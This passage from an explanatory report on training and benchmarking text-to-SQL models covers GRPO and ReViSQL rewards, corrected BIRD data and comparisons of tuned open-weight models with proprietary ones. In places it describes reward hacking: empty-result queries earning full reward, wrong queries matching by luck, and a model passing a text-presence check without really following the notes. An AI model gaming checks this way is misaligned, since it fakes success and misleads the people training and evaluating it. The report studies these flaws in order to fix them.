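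An answer's advantage also depends on the rewards of the other answers. If the other three answers had all earned 1, the answer with 0.8 would have had an advantage of −1.73. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2027) found that their starting model failed every attempt at 15.1% of its training questions, mostly those with nested queries or several joined tables. On these questions, a bonus for valid SQL can only teach the model to write wrong queries that run. The researchers instead had a stronger model write worked solutions, kept only those whose queries returned the gold result, and used them for supervised training between the GRPO updates.

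*Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two routes directly on small models learning to write SPARQL, a query language for linked data. Supervised training on gold queries did better than GRPO, probably because a gold query gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives only one reward at the end of a long answer.

### What mattered in training Arctic

Yao and colleagues reported how the 32-billion-parameter model's score changed as they changed the training:

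| Starting model and training | BIRD development set (%) |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (trained for mathematics and general reasoning), GRPO | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the older algorithm PPO | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, GRPO | 64.9 |
| The same, with online training | 66.6 |
| OmniSQL-32B, GRPO with online training | 67.9 |
| The same, with a modified version of OmniSQL's prompt | 70.5 |

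In online training, the model learns from new answers that it writes as it improves. The starting model made the largest difference. QwQ began more than ten points behind the Qwen coding model, and reinforcement learning could not close the gap. Supervised training is therefore useful preparation, because a model that already gets some answers right gives GRPO something to reinforce. Snowflake's *Smaller Models, Smarter SQL* describes GRPO as suited to training in which many early queries fail, and gives this as a reason for choosing it. Changing the prompt added 2.6 points, more than switching from PPO to GRPO.

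The team also removed questions whose gold query returned no rows, because a model could earn the full reward on them with any query that returns nothing, such as one whose condition is never true. They dropped queries that took more than five seconds to run. Together these filters removed about 1,400 of BIRD's 9,428 training questions.

To add training data, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the empty tables that came with a set of synthetic questions. Adding these questions unfiltered lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.9% to 64.6%. They then kept only the questions that their best model had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts, and the score rose to 66.5%. The final training set had about 28,000 questions. Having language models rewrite BIRD's questions gave no improvement, probably because the new questions were too similar to the old ones.

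The finished model scored 71.8% on BIRD's hidden test set. The database company Databricks then used RLVR on BIRD's training set alone and reached 73.56% with a single answer per question, according to Dave and colleagues. But these teams measured their progress on uncorrected BIRD questions, so their gains may partly come from models learning to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### Correcting the training data

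Zhu, Choi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the training set itself. Their method, ReViSQL, is RLVR on corrected data. They drew 2,500 questions at random from BIRD's training set, and SQL experts corrected them in two to four rounds. They call the result BIRD-Platinum. Each question went through five stages:

1. The AI reviewer from the audit of BIRD Mini-Dev wrote a report on possible errors.
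2. An expert examined the question, its notes and the gold query before reading the AI's report, and then drafted a correction.
3. A second expert repeated the examination and checked the draft. If they disagreed, a third expert revised it.
4. If the disagreement persisted, three experts met to settle it. They dropped questions that the database could not answer.
5. A program checked that the corrected gold query returned some rows and that its result differed from the original query's.

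The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the questions. They corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes, and dropped 1.5% of the questions as unanswerable. One question was how many male users had posted a tweet with more than 1,000 likes, but the gold query used a threshold of 10 and counted a user once for every tweet. Another was about basketball players' range of body mass index, and the gold query included players whose height or weight was missing. A third was which films had the most ratings, and the gold query returned only one film even if several tied.

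The experts also changed how the program scores some answers. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, the program accepts any two from the full list. If a question asks for the rows in a particular order, the program compares them position by position.

Of the errors the AI reviewer reported, 90.6% were real, but it found only 24.5% of all the errors. In the Mini-Dev audit, it had caught most of the errors that Arcwise already knew about. The experts' longer checklist for the training data, which covers ties, duplicates and missing values, may explain part of the difference. The experts also made mistakes, and 16.2% of their first-round corrections failed the second expert's check.

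### The ReViSQL reward

During training, the model can run up to five exploratory queries before giving its final answer. The plain version of the reward is 1 if the final query's result matches the gold result and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this reward and corrected both in a version called ReViSQL-BIRD.

One weakness of the reward is that a wrong query can match the correct result by luck. In a pilot run, the equivalence checker VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the rewarded queries, and the share did not fall as the model improved. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model used the supplied notes. One note defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model used its own definition, a value below 5. In eight of 33 wrong answers on validation questions, the model ignored a note in this way.

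The new reward for an answer τ to a question with gold query *a* is

$$R(\tau, a) = \rho(\tau, a) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \, \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } \tau \text{ breaks rule } k]$$

$$\rho(\tau, a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ} \\ 1 - \beta & \text{if the results match but VeriEQL refutes the query} \\ 1 & \text{if the results match and VeriEQL does not refute it} \end{cases}$$

with β = 0.2 and every λ = 0.1. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. VeriEQL runs only when the results match, and it looks for a database with at most two rows per table on which the two queries disagree. Two rows are enough to expose the query that averaged item prices instead of order totals, because one order with two items makes the results differ. If VeriEQL runs out of time or cannot handle the query, the answer keeps the full reward.

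By its second turn, the model must write out what each note requires of the query. In its final response, it must go through the notes again and confirm that the query follows them. Breaking either rule carries a penalty of 0.1. With these penalties in training, only one of 23 wrong answers on the validation questions ignored a note, down from eight of 33. The counts are small, and the drop just misses significance at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.07, two-sided Fisher's exact test). The program also checks only that the required text is there, so a model could pass without checking the notes carefully.

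The deduction for a lucky match is mild. In the four-answer example, the answer with a reward of 0.8 still had an advantage of 0.77, so training would make it more likely. Its advantage would be negative only if the group's mean reward were above 0.8. If it is the only match in its group, it gets the same advantage as with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. The check therefore matters most on questions that the model already answers well, where most answers in the group get the full reward.

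Zhu and colleagues updated the model with CISPO, a loss function related to GRPO. Like GRPO, CISPO makes answers more or less likely according to their advantages, but it caps each token's weight in the update without setting a minimum. They chose it because it makes training more stable and lets the model learn more from the same number of answers.

### What each part contributed

Zhu and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6 in different ways and tested each version on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, which corrects only the gold queries, and Arcwise-Plat-Full, which also corrects the questions and notes. The scores below follow from their final results and the differences that they report:

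| Training | Arcwise-Plat-SQL (%) | Change from base | Arcwise-Plat-Full (%) | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 81.3 | | 84.9 | |
| Original BIRD training set, new reward | 74.3 | −7.0 | 79.9 | −5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum, plain reward | 88.6 | +7.2 | 90.0 | +5.0 |
| BIRD-Platinum, new reward | 91.4 | +10.0 | 93.8 | +8.8 |

The original training set is 3.8 times as large as BIRD-Platinum, but it made the model worse, even with the new reward. On corrected data, the new reward added 2.8 points on the first test and 3.8 on the second.

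In the shop database, Ada has placed two orders and Ben one, so the right answer to "How many customers have placed an order?" is 2. A gold query without DISTINCT counts Ada twice and returns 3. If the model writes four queries, two with DISTINCT and two without, the correct ones earn 0 and the wrong ones earn 1. Their advantages are −1 and +1, so the update makes the correct query less likely and the wrong one more likely. In BIRD-Platinum, the experts accepted a new gold query only if it changed the result, so the reward went to the wrong result for about half of the original training questions.

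This damage is greatest for a strong model, because it already writes many correct queries that the bad labels will penalise. Zhu and colleagues found that, after training on the uncorrected data, the model used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service the researchers used for training, also concludes in its account of the project that changes to the algorithm could not make up for mislabelled data.

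Training on corrected data also helped a second model. Zhu and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B with the plain reward on each set. The version trained on BIRD-Platinum scored 16.1 points higher on Arcwise-Plat-SQL and 11.0 higher on Arcwise-Plat-Full. Some of the same researchers corrected both BIRD-Platinum and these test sets, so a model could gain points by learning their habits, such as how they handle ties. But the BIRD-Platinum version also scored 11.8 points higher on the SQLite questions in Spider 2.0 and 14.0 higher on Spider 2.0-Snow. Other people wrote those benchmarks, which have errors of their own.

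The evidence for the new reward is weaker. The gains of 2.8 and 3.8 points amount to 14 and 19 more correct answers out of 498. The version with the new reward also had a longer prompt, which told the model to work through the notes. The comparison therefore does not separate the effects of the prompt, the equivalence check and the penalties.

Another experiment raises doubts about the equivalence check in particular. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, ran each query on the original database and on hidden copies with altered data, and gave the full reward only if all the results matched. On 1,814 queries with deliberate bugs, this cut the share that earned the full reward from 29.5% to 16.8%, and rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. But training on a version of the stricter reward did not produce a better model. Over three runs, models trained this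 way answered 8.4% of the team's own test questions correctly, compared with 11.7% for models trained on the ordinary reward. They did better in one run and worse in the other two.

Rai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two rewards disagreeing on only 5% to 7% of the answers. In ReViSQL's pilot run, VeriEQL flagged about a third of the rewarded queries, so there was more to correct. Rai and colleagues' model was also very small, at 3.35 billion parameters. Still, the effect of the stricter reward varied by as much as 8.4 points across their three runs, which is more than the whole gain from ReViSQL's new reward.

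### What the recipe needs

The number of training examples has fallen sharply from one method to the next, while the human work on each example has grown:

| Model | Starting model | Training examples | Who made or checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.5 million, plus Spider and BIRD | Language models, with automatic filters |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-32B | OmniSQL-32B | About 28,000 | The original annotators and language models, with automatic filters |
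| ReViSQL | Kimi-K2.6 | About 2,500 | SQL experts, in two to four rounds |

The comparison makes ReViSQL look slightly better than it should, because its starting model, Kimi-K2.6, is much stronger than the other two and needs less training. Of the 2,500 questions, 85% were used for training and the rest for choosing the best version of the model.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how long the corrections took, but two to four rounds on 2,500 questions make 5,000 to 10,000 reviews. If each took 15 minutes, one expert would need 1,250 to 2,500 hours, or roughly 8 to 17 months of full-time work. The reviewers need to know SQL well and understand the data, since many of the errors are about what a column means.

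The computing needs vary more. Training the three sizes of OmniSQL took 6, 12 and 20 days on a machine with eight Nvidia A800 processors, and the extra general training for the largest CodeS model took about 16 days. ReViSQL trains only a small added module, using a method called LoRA. The training ran on Tinker, so the researchers did not need their own hardware to train such a large model. They do not give the cost. Rai and colleagues trained two versions of their small model in about seven hours on one processor for about $5.

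RLVR also needs a working copy of each database, because each answer requires running at least one query and often several. In the SPARQL experiment, running queries took up most of the training time. According to Thinking Machines, VeriEQL accounts for less than 0.1% of the cost of training, but in ReViSQL it works only for SQLite. A company that uses Snowflake or BigQuery would need another way to catch lucky matches, such as Rai and colleagues' altered database copies, which added about a millisecond of processor time per answer.

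BIRD-Platinum and the ReViSQL code are public, so other developers can use them without repeating the expert corrections if their databases are similar enough to BIRD's. A company whose tables and terms are very different would have to write and check its own examples. The CodeS method would let it start with less manual work. The CodeS developers wrote a few question-SQL pairs by hand from real users' questions, had GPT-3.5 generate more like them, and filled 75 standard query templates with the new database's tables and columns. Nobody checked the added pairs one by one, so errors in them could harm RLVR training in the same way as those in BIRD's original labels.

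## Results on SQL, fine-tuned open models against proprietary ones

Since 2023, fine-tuned open-weight models have repeatedly beaten proprietary general-purpose models on BIRD and its corrected versions. On Spider 2.0 and on hospital records, they match or trail the proprietary models. Test conditions vary between comparisons, mainly in how many answers a model may generate, whether it runs within a pipeline, and whether it receives the benchmark's notes.

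### Small models against GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4, answering on its own, entered BIRD's leaderboard in July 2023 with 54.89% on the hidden test set. The fine-tuned CodeS models passed it in October, with 60.37% for the 15-billion-parameter version and 59.25% for the 7-billion one. By January 2024 a pipeline built around GPT-4 had reached 65.45%, and in July 2024 the company Distyl AI reached 71.83% with a pipeline built on GPT-4o. Snowflake later announced that its 32-billion-parameter Arctic model had the highest accuracy on BIRD of any open or proprietary model. Arctic scored 71.8%, about the same as Distyl AI's pipeline, so the claim makes sense only for models that answer without a pipeline.

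Cai and colleagues give scores for two tuned models of 7 billion parameters and two of OpenAI's older models, on four sets of questions. Both tuned models had trained on BIRD, and OmniSQL also on Spider:

| Model | BIRD development set (%) | Spider test set (%) | Hospital records, EHRSQL (%) | Science databases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAL-SQL 7B | 64.9 | 85.3 | 36.2 | 53.9 |
| OmniSQL 7B | 63.9 | 87.9 | 34.9 | 50.2 |
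| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 83.2 | 44.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.0 | 83.4 | 43.1 | 59.2 |

Even against proprietary models from 2024, the two tuned models kept their advantage on only some unfamiliar databases. They led by two or three points on BIRD and trailed GPT-4o by nine or ten on hospital records. COAL-SQL also led by about two points on Spider, which it had not trained on, but both tuned models trailed on the science databases.

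GPT-4o also scored much higher with the pipeline in *DexterSQL* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026). The pipeline analyses easily confused columns in advance, writes queries by three different routes, and repairs them with rules learned from mistakes on BIRD's training set, without changing the model's parameters. With GPT-4o it scored 72.1% on the BIRD development set, ten points above the model alone and seven above COAL-SQL. With only the model changed, it scored 70.4% using OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and 72.9% using the newer, proprietary GPT-5.2, a gap of 2.5 points.

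GPT-4 and GPT-4o are obsolete, but new papers still use them as baselines. *VCoT-SQL* (2026), from November, trains one module to write a query and another to check and repair it. It scored 66.82% on the BIRD development set, against 61.93% for GPT-4o and 62.06% for GPT-4 Turbo. The two GPT figures match the ones that Cai and colleagues give, so both papers probably took them from the same earlier work. Such results show how much fine-tuning can add to a small model, but not how that model compares with the proprietary models a company could buy today.

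### ReViSQL-K2.6 against GPT-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The strongest recent case for the tuned models is ReViSQL-K2.6, the version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 that researchers at the University of Illinois trained on corrected BIRD questions. Zhu and Choi tested it on both corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. Arcwise-Plat-SQL keeps the original questions and notes, while Arcwise-Plat-Full corrects them too. Every system received BIRD's notes.

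Zhu and Choi used the five best pipelines with public code on BIRD's leaderboard on 1 May 2026 for comparison. Although their code is public, three of the five ran on GPT-5.2, a proprietary model. In two of those three, OpenSearch and GenaSQL, Zhu and Choi had replaced older models with GPT-5.2. They priced proprietary models at the official rate and open-weight models at the lowest rate that any of four providers charged for the base model.

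| System | Model that writes the SQL | Arcwise-Plat-SQL (%) | Arcwise-Plat-Full (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReViSQL-K2.6, 16 answers | Kimi-K2.6, tuned | 93.0 | 94.2 | $0.56 |
| ReViSQL-K2.6, one answer | Kimi-K2.6, tuned | 91.4 | 93.8 | $0.035 |
| ReViSQL-235B, one answer | Qwen3-235B, tuned | 87.3 | 88.8 | $0.0077 |
| OpenSearch | GPT-5.2 | 82.9 | 88.2 | $0.056 |
| GenaSQL | GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 84.9 | $0.063 |
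| Contextual-SQL | Open-weight 32B model | 75.1 | 79.1 | $0.38 |
| SHARE | GPT-5.2, refined by three small models | 71.3 | 75.7 | $0.0056 |
| CSC-SQL | Open-weight 32B model | 71.1 | 75.7 | $0.0029 |

With a single answer per question, ReViSQL-K2.6 got 455 of the 498 questions right on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, and OpenSearch got 413. The 42-question difference is significant under McNemar's test however much their mistakes overlap. ReViSQL-K2.6 also cost 37% less per question. Before training, Kimi-K2.6 scored 81.3%, about level with the GPT-5.2 pipelines, so nearly all the lead came from training.

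ReViSQL-K2.6's lead over OpenSearch narrows from 8.4 points to 5.6 on Arcwise-Plat-Full. Correcting the questions and notes raised OpenSearch's score by 5.2 points and ReViSQL-K2.6's by only 2.4. Some of the tuned model's advantage on the noisier set therefore comes from handling BIRD's confusing questions, which resemble those it was trained on. A company whose questions are confusing in other ways might not see that part of the gain.

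Self-consistency raises the score further. The model answers each question 16 times, and a program groups the queries by the results they return and picks one at random from the largest group. Because the choice is random, Zhu and Choi ran the procedure five times and averaged the scores. The average, 92.97%, is 1.6 points above the score from a single answer, but the procedure costs 16 times as much, or about $33 for each additional correct answer. The average is also 0.01 points above the human score of 92.96%, but its 95% interval runs from 90.4% to 94.9%, and the human score comes from different questions.

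Voting does not explain ReViSQL-K2.6's lead over other single models. Zhu and Choi sampled between 4 and 32 answers per question from it, GPT-5.2 and four open-weight SQL models, and it led the others by 12.7 to 24.7 points at every count. With four answers, it beat all of them with 32. But Zhu and Choi ran GPT-5.2 with the same settings as their own model. If those included the limit of 3,072 tokens per turn from training, GPT-5.2 had fewer tokens for reasoning than its customers would normally allow.

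There is much less evidence comparing fine-tuned open models with stronger proprietary ones. Thinking Machines reported in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, which would leave them roughly six points behind a single answer from ReViSQL-K2.6. It gave no exact scores in its text and did not publish the prompts or reasoning settings it used for the two models. It also reported that ReViSQL-K2.6 costs 12–15% as much as they do. That implies they cost $0.23–$0.29 a question if the figure refers to one ReViSQL-K2.6 answer at $0.035, or $3.70–$4.70 if it refers to 16 answers at $0.56. Both proprietary models have since had successors, which neither team tested.

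Several of the parties behind this result had an interest in the fine-tuned model doing well, and none had an interest in the opposite outcome. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service the researchers used to train the model, and it concludes from the result that custom models can outperform the frontier on many tasks, often for much less money. Bridgewater AIA Labs helped pay for the research, and one of the researchers also works there. The Illinois group helped correct both the training questions and the test questions. None of this makes the scores wrong, and the data and code are public.

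The cost figures also favour ReViSQL because they are calculated as if a tuned model cost the same per token as the base model does from a provider that serves many customers at once. A company running its own copy would pay that little only if it had enough questions to keep the hardware busy.

### Spider 2.0

Zhu and Choi tested ReViSQL-235B, the sister model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, on Spider 2.0, which has larger databases and longer queries. The test was out-of-domain because the model had been trained only on BIRD questions.

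On the 135 questions that use SQLite, ReViSQL-235B got 50 right (37.0%), against 47 (34.8%) for GenaSQL and 46 (34.1%) for OpenSearch, both running on GPT-5.2. The three-question lead over GenaSQL cannot be significant under McNemar's test, because the smallest possible p-value for a lead of that size is 0.25. OpenSearch was also at a disadvantage, because it normally shows the model similar solved examples and Spider 2.0 has no training set to draw them from. The tuned model and the proprietary pipelines were level on this test, but ReViSQL-235B cost about an eighth as much as GenaSQL.

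ReViSQL-235B reached 55.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow by generating 128 answers per question. At $0.0077 an answer, that would cost about a dollar per question, and the longer Snowflake prompts probably raise the cost. Zhu and Choi also had to add programs that their method otherwise avoids, one to translate the model's exploratory queries from SQLite to Snowflake and another to shorten the schemas to fit the model's input.

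Zhu and Choi compare this score with three systems that run on larger open-weight models, and ReViSQL-235B beat the best of them by four questions. The official leaderboard, run by Lei and colleagues, has much stronger entries. These are some of its scores on 31 May 2026, with ReViSQL-235B, which is not on the leaderboard, added for comparison:

| System | Model named in the entry | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
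| Native mini | none | 90.31 |
| Ask Data (AT&T and RelationalAI) | none | 86.28 |
| Prism Swarm (Paytm) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.63 |
| LingXi Agent (Ant Group) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.89 |
| QiSi-SQL (Ant Group) | DeepSeek 3.2, open-weight | 70.38 |
| SSDAT | GPT-5 | 65.63 |
| DSR-SQL | DeepSeek-R1, open-weight | 63.80 |
| *ReViSQL-235B, 128 answers* | *Qwen3-235B, tuned* | *55.58* |
| AutoLink | DeepSeek-R1, open-weight | 54.84 |
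| Spider-Agent | Qwen3-Coder, open-weight | 31.08 |
| Spider-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | CodeS-15B, tuned | 0.00 |

ReViSQL-235B would have come 17th. The best entry naming an open-weight model is 12 points behind the best naming a proprietary one. CodeS-15B, which beat GPT-4 on BIRD in 2023, answered no questions correctly.

On this benchmark, the system around the model affects scores at least as much as the model does. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% in Spider-Agent, the benchmark team's own simple agent, 38.39% in a system from the company Chat2DB, and 61.43% in one from the delivery company Meituan. Within Spider-Agent, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder scored five points higher than Claude Sonnet 4. The top scores may be somewhat inflated because in December 2024 the benchmark team published the expected results for every question, so developers can tune their systems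 against them.

Proprietary models have a clearer lead on *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (July 2026), a newer offshoot that tests queries calling Snowflake's built-in AI functions. All models ran in the Spider-Agent framework and had access to the functions' documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 69.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1%. The best open-weight model scored 58.1%, and the others scored between 44.9% and 57.0%. Three agent frameworks designed for ordinary text-to-SQL did no better than Spider-Agent when they used the same model. Queries of this kind are new, so public training sets such as BIRD's have nothing like them.

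### The BIRD leaderboard and Gemini-SQL2

The owner of a proprietary model can specialise it too. Google Research did this with Gemini-SQL2, a text-to-SQL system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, the system took first place on BIRD in June 2026 with 80.04%. Google reported about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and around 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google clearly has a stake in this comparison, as Thinking Machines does in the other one.

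Google did not make this comparison, but Arctic's 71.8%, from 2025, falls between the scores of the two general-purpose frontier models of 2026. With 1,789 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the three are level. A tuned open-weight model with 32 billion parameters therefore matched much larger and newer proprietary models on BIRD's own test. The specialised proprietary system beat all three by at least seven points.

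Google has published no paper on Gemini-SQL2, so it is unclear how it achieved this result. It probably used fine-tuning, since Google Cloud had earlier described tuning a Gemini model for the part of the leaderboard that ranks single trained models. Google has not announced a public release either, so customers in June 2026 had to choose between ordinary Gemini and the rivals that scored in the low 70s. According to Thinking Machines, the top score on the leaderboard was 82% by August.

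Gemini-SQL2's 80.04% and ReViSQL-K2.6's 91.4% can't be ranked against each other because they come from different test sets. Google's score comes from BIRD's hidden test set, with any errors in its gold queries uncorrected, while ReViSQL-K2.6's comes from 498 public questions with corrected gold queries. The corrections changed 80 of those 498 queries, or 16.1%. If the hidden set has a similar error rate, a system that always wrote a correct query could lose up to 16 points there. Thinking Machines mistakenly compares scores from corrected and uncorrected questions when it describes ReViSQL-K2.6 as much more accurate than any pipeline on the leaderboard.

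### AIMultiple's test of current models

The most recent scores for proprietary models come from *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, in which Sarı, of the research company AIMultiple, compared 83 models in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 87.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 86.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 78.6%. Each score has a sampling error of about one and a half points, so the top two are effectively tied. Other proprietary models did far worse, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 65.1% and GPT-6 Sol with 53.8%. The more expensive Pro versions of both scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones.

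It is tempting to set 87.8% beside ReViSQL-K2.6's 91.4% and conclude that the tuned model is still 3.6 points ahead. The scoring shows why that would be a mistake:

1. The model receives a question and short descriptions of 11 databases. It may make up to nine tool calls to look around, and must then name a database and write a query. It does not get BIRD's notes, because they can give away which database is the right one.
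2. If the model names the wrong database, the question drops out of its SQL score.
3. Five language models reviewed the gold queries beforehand. Sarı removed the 236 of 759 questions (31.1%) whose gold query at least three of them judged to be broken.
4. For the remaining questions, the result must match the gold result exactly. Returning an extra column counts as a failure.

Sarı also publishes two other scores. The strict score keeps the questions with broken gold queries. The reviewed score keeps them too, but adds credit for answers that a jury of three language models accepts, even if they differ from the gold result. For Claude Sonnet 5, the three methods gave very different pictures of the same set of answers:

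| Score | Calculation | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 211 matches out of 679 questions | 31.1 |
| Main score, without broken gold queries | 180 matches out of 468 questions | 38.5 |
| Reviewed | 211 matches and 271 answers accepted by the jury, out of 679 | 71.0 |

Of the 271 accepted answers, 154 were equivalent to the gold answer, often with an extra column or a different layout. In the other 117 cases, the jury preferred the model's query to the gold query. When asked which state Mercer University is in, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the right state but failed the strict comparison because it also returned the university's name and city. GLM 5.3 also failed, but it made a real mistake by searching for any name containing "Mercer", which also returned a community college in New Jersey.

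The jury looks only at failures, so it can raise a model's score but not lower it, and no independent person has checked all its verdicts. Sarı calls the reviewed score a supplementary estimate. The true accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 is probably between 31% and 71%, a range too wide to settle a comparison with any other model.

Besides the scoring, one difference from the ReViSQL test is the notes. Sarı ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same questions with and without them, and it scored 76.2% with the notes and 67.5% without. If Claude Opus 5.5 gained even half as much, it would overtake ReViSQL-K2.6's 91.4%, although at 87.8% it has less room to improve. ReViSQL-K2.6 always had the notes, and its training rewarded it for using them.

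The questions also differ. Of Sarı's 759 questions, 560 come from BIRD's training set. ReViSQL was trained on 2,500 questions drawn at random from the same set, which should include about 150 of the 560. Running ReViSQL-K2.6 on Sarı's questions would therefore test it partly on its own training data. The proprietary models may also have been trained on BIRD's training set, which is public, but nobody outside the companies knows.

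Even within Sarı's test, the models did not necessarily answer the same questions, because a model that is good at picking the database reaches more of the hard ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 717 questions, 21.8% of them in the group whose database is hardest to identify, while Amazon's Nova Lite reached 285, 7.7% of them in that group. The harnesses also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's own Claude Code program at medium reasoning effort, while Fable 5.2 ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers. Sarı concludes that a fair comparison would give every model the correct database for the same questions, but has not yet run one.

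The costs are a little easier to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $88.66 for the 759 questions, or about 12 cents each, including choosing a database. That is more than three times the 3.5 cents that ReViSQL-K2.6 cost for one answer. Gemini 3 Flash cost about one cent a question and scored 67.7%.

### Clinical SQL

Hospital records are a hard test of whether skill on BIRD carries over, because the questions depend on medical codes and the timing of events. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CLINSQL, a set of 633 tasks on the hospital records database MIMIC-IV. One task concerns women aged 76 to 86 on Medicare who arrived from another hospital with a heart attack. The model has to find how many were readmitted within 30 days, and compare the length of their original stays with those of the other patients.

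Each of 22 models reasoned step by step before writing its query and had up to two attempts to fix it if the database returned an error. GPT-5 then graded the work against a checklist that experts had written for each task. The SQL score rates the query, and the execution score rates whether the results have the right format and fall within clinically plausible ranges.

| Model | Type | SQL score (%) | Execution score (%) |
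|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 42.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 47.3 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 44.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 45.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | open-weight, for coding | 39.1 | 58.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | open-weight, for medicine | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| SQLCoder-7B-2 | open-weight, for SQL | 5.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5-mini beat the best open-weight model by 5.5 points on execution, but DeepSeek-R1 had a higher SQL score than GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another proprietary model, had the highest SQL score at 47.5%, so every model failed more than half the time on that measure. The SQL score may be the better guide to whether a doctor could trust an answer, because a faulty query can return a plausible result. GPT-5 was the grader, which might have helped OpenAI's models, although GPT-5 itself scored below DeepSeek-R1 on execution.

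SQLCoder-7B-2, the only model in the test that had specialised in SQL, scored zero. It is a small model from 2024, so its failure is little evidence of what the training described in the previous section would achieve on these records. However, the newer COAL-SQL, which was trained on BIRD, also fell short on EHRSQL, trailing GPT-4o by almost nine points.

Information about the database mattered more than the choice between the leading models. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the correct diagnosis codes and the expected columns, its execution score on the validation questions rose by 10.2 points on medium tasks and 7.2 on hard ones. Both gains were larger than GPT-5-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1.

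### Who led, on what and when

The scores in different rows come from different questions and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test and date | Leader | Compared with | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD hidden test, 2023 | CodeS-15B, tuned open-weight, 60.4% | GPT-4, 54.9% | Notes supplied; no pipeline around GPT-4, which is now obsolete | BIRD |
| BIRD development set, 2026 | GPT-5.2, 72.9% | GPT-OSS-120B, open-weight, 70.4% | Same pipeline; neither model tuned | Pramanik and colleagues |
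| EHRSQL hospital records, 2026 | GPT-4o, 44.9% | COAL-SQL 7B, tuned open-weight, 36.2% | Out-of-domain for the tuned model | Cai and colleagues |
| Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard, May 2026 | Native mini, model not named, 90.3% | Best with a named proprietary model, 82.6%; best with a named open-weight model, 70.4% | Different agents; expected results public | Lei and colleagues |
| BIRD leaderboard, June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2, specialised proprietary, 80.0% | GPT-5.5, 72.8%; Claude Opus 4.6, 70.9% | Google's figures; system not released | The Decoder |
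| Spider 2.0-AIFunc, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 70.3% | Best open-weight model, 58.1% | Same simple agent; queries call AI functions | *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL, 2026 | ReViSQL-K2.6, tuned open-weight, 91.4% with one answer, 93.0% with 16 | OpenSearch on GPT-5.2, 82.9% | Notes supplied; corrected gold queries; $0.035 or $0.56 against $0.056 | Zhu and Choi |
| Arcwise-Plat-SQL, August 2026 | ReViSQL-K2.6, as above | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, mid-80s | Frontier models' settings not given; the source sells the training service | Thinking Machines |
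| Spider 2.0, SQLite questions, 2026 | Tie: ReViSQL-235B, tuned open-weight, 37.0% | GenaSQL on GPT-5.2, 34.8% | 135 questions; out-of-domain for the tuned model, which cost an eighth as much | Zhu and Choi |
| CLINSQL, 2026 | GPT-5-mini, 74.7% | DeepSeek-R1, open-weight, 69.2% | Execution score; GPT-5 as judge; models from 2025 | Shen and colleagues |
| AIMultiple, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.8% | Claude Fable 5.2, 86.4%; GPT-6.1 Sol, 65.1% | No notes; model picks the database; questions differ by model | Sarı |

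## Why a stronger general model can lose on a narrow task

Tuned open-weight models have beaten stronger general models on BIRD, but on Spider 2.0 and on hospital records the lead shrinks or disappears. Four explanations could account for this pattern, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it claims | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | The tuned model has learned how the benchmark's annotators like their answers, such as which columns to return and how to treat ties and missing values | The lead disappears on questions that other people wrote, or when the general model's prompt spells out the conventions |
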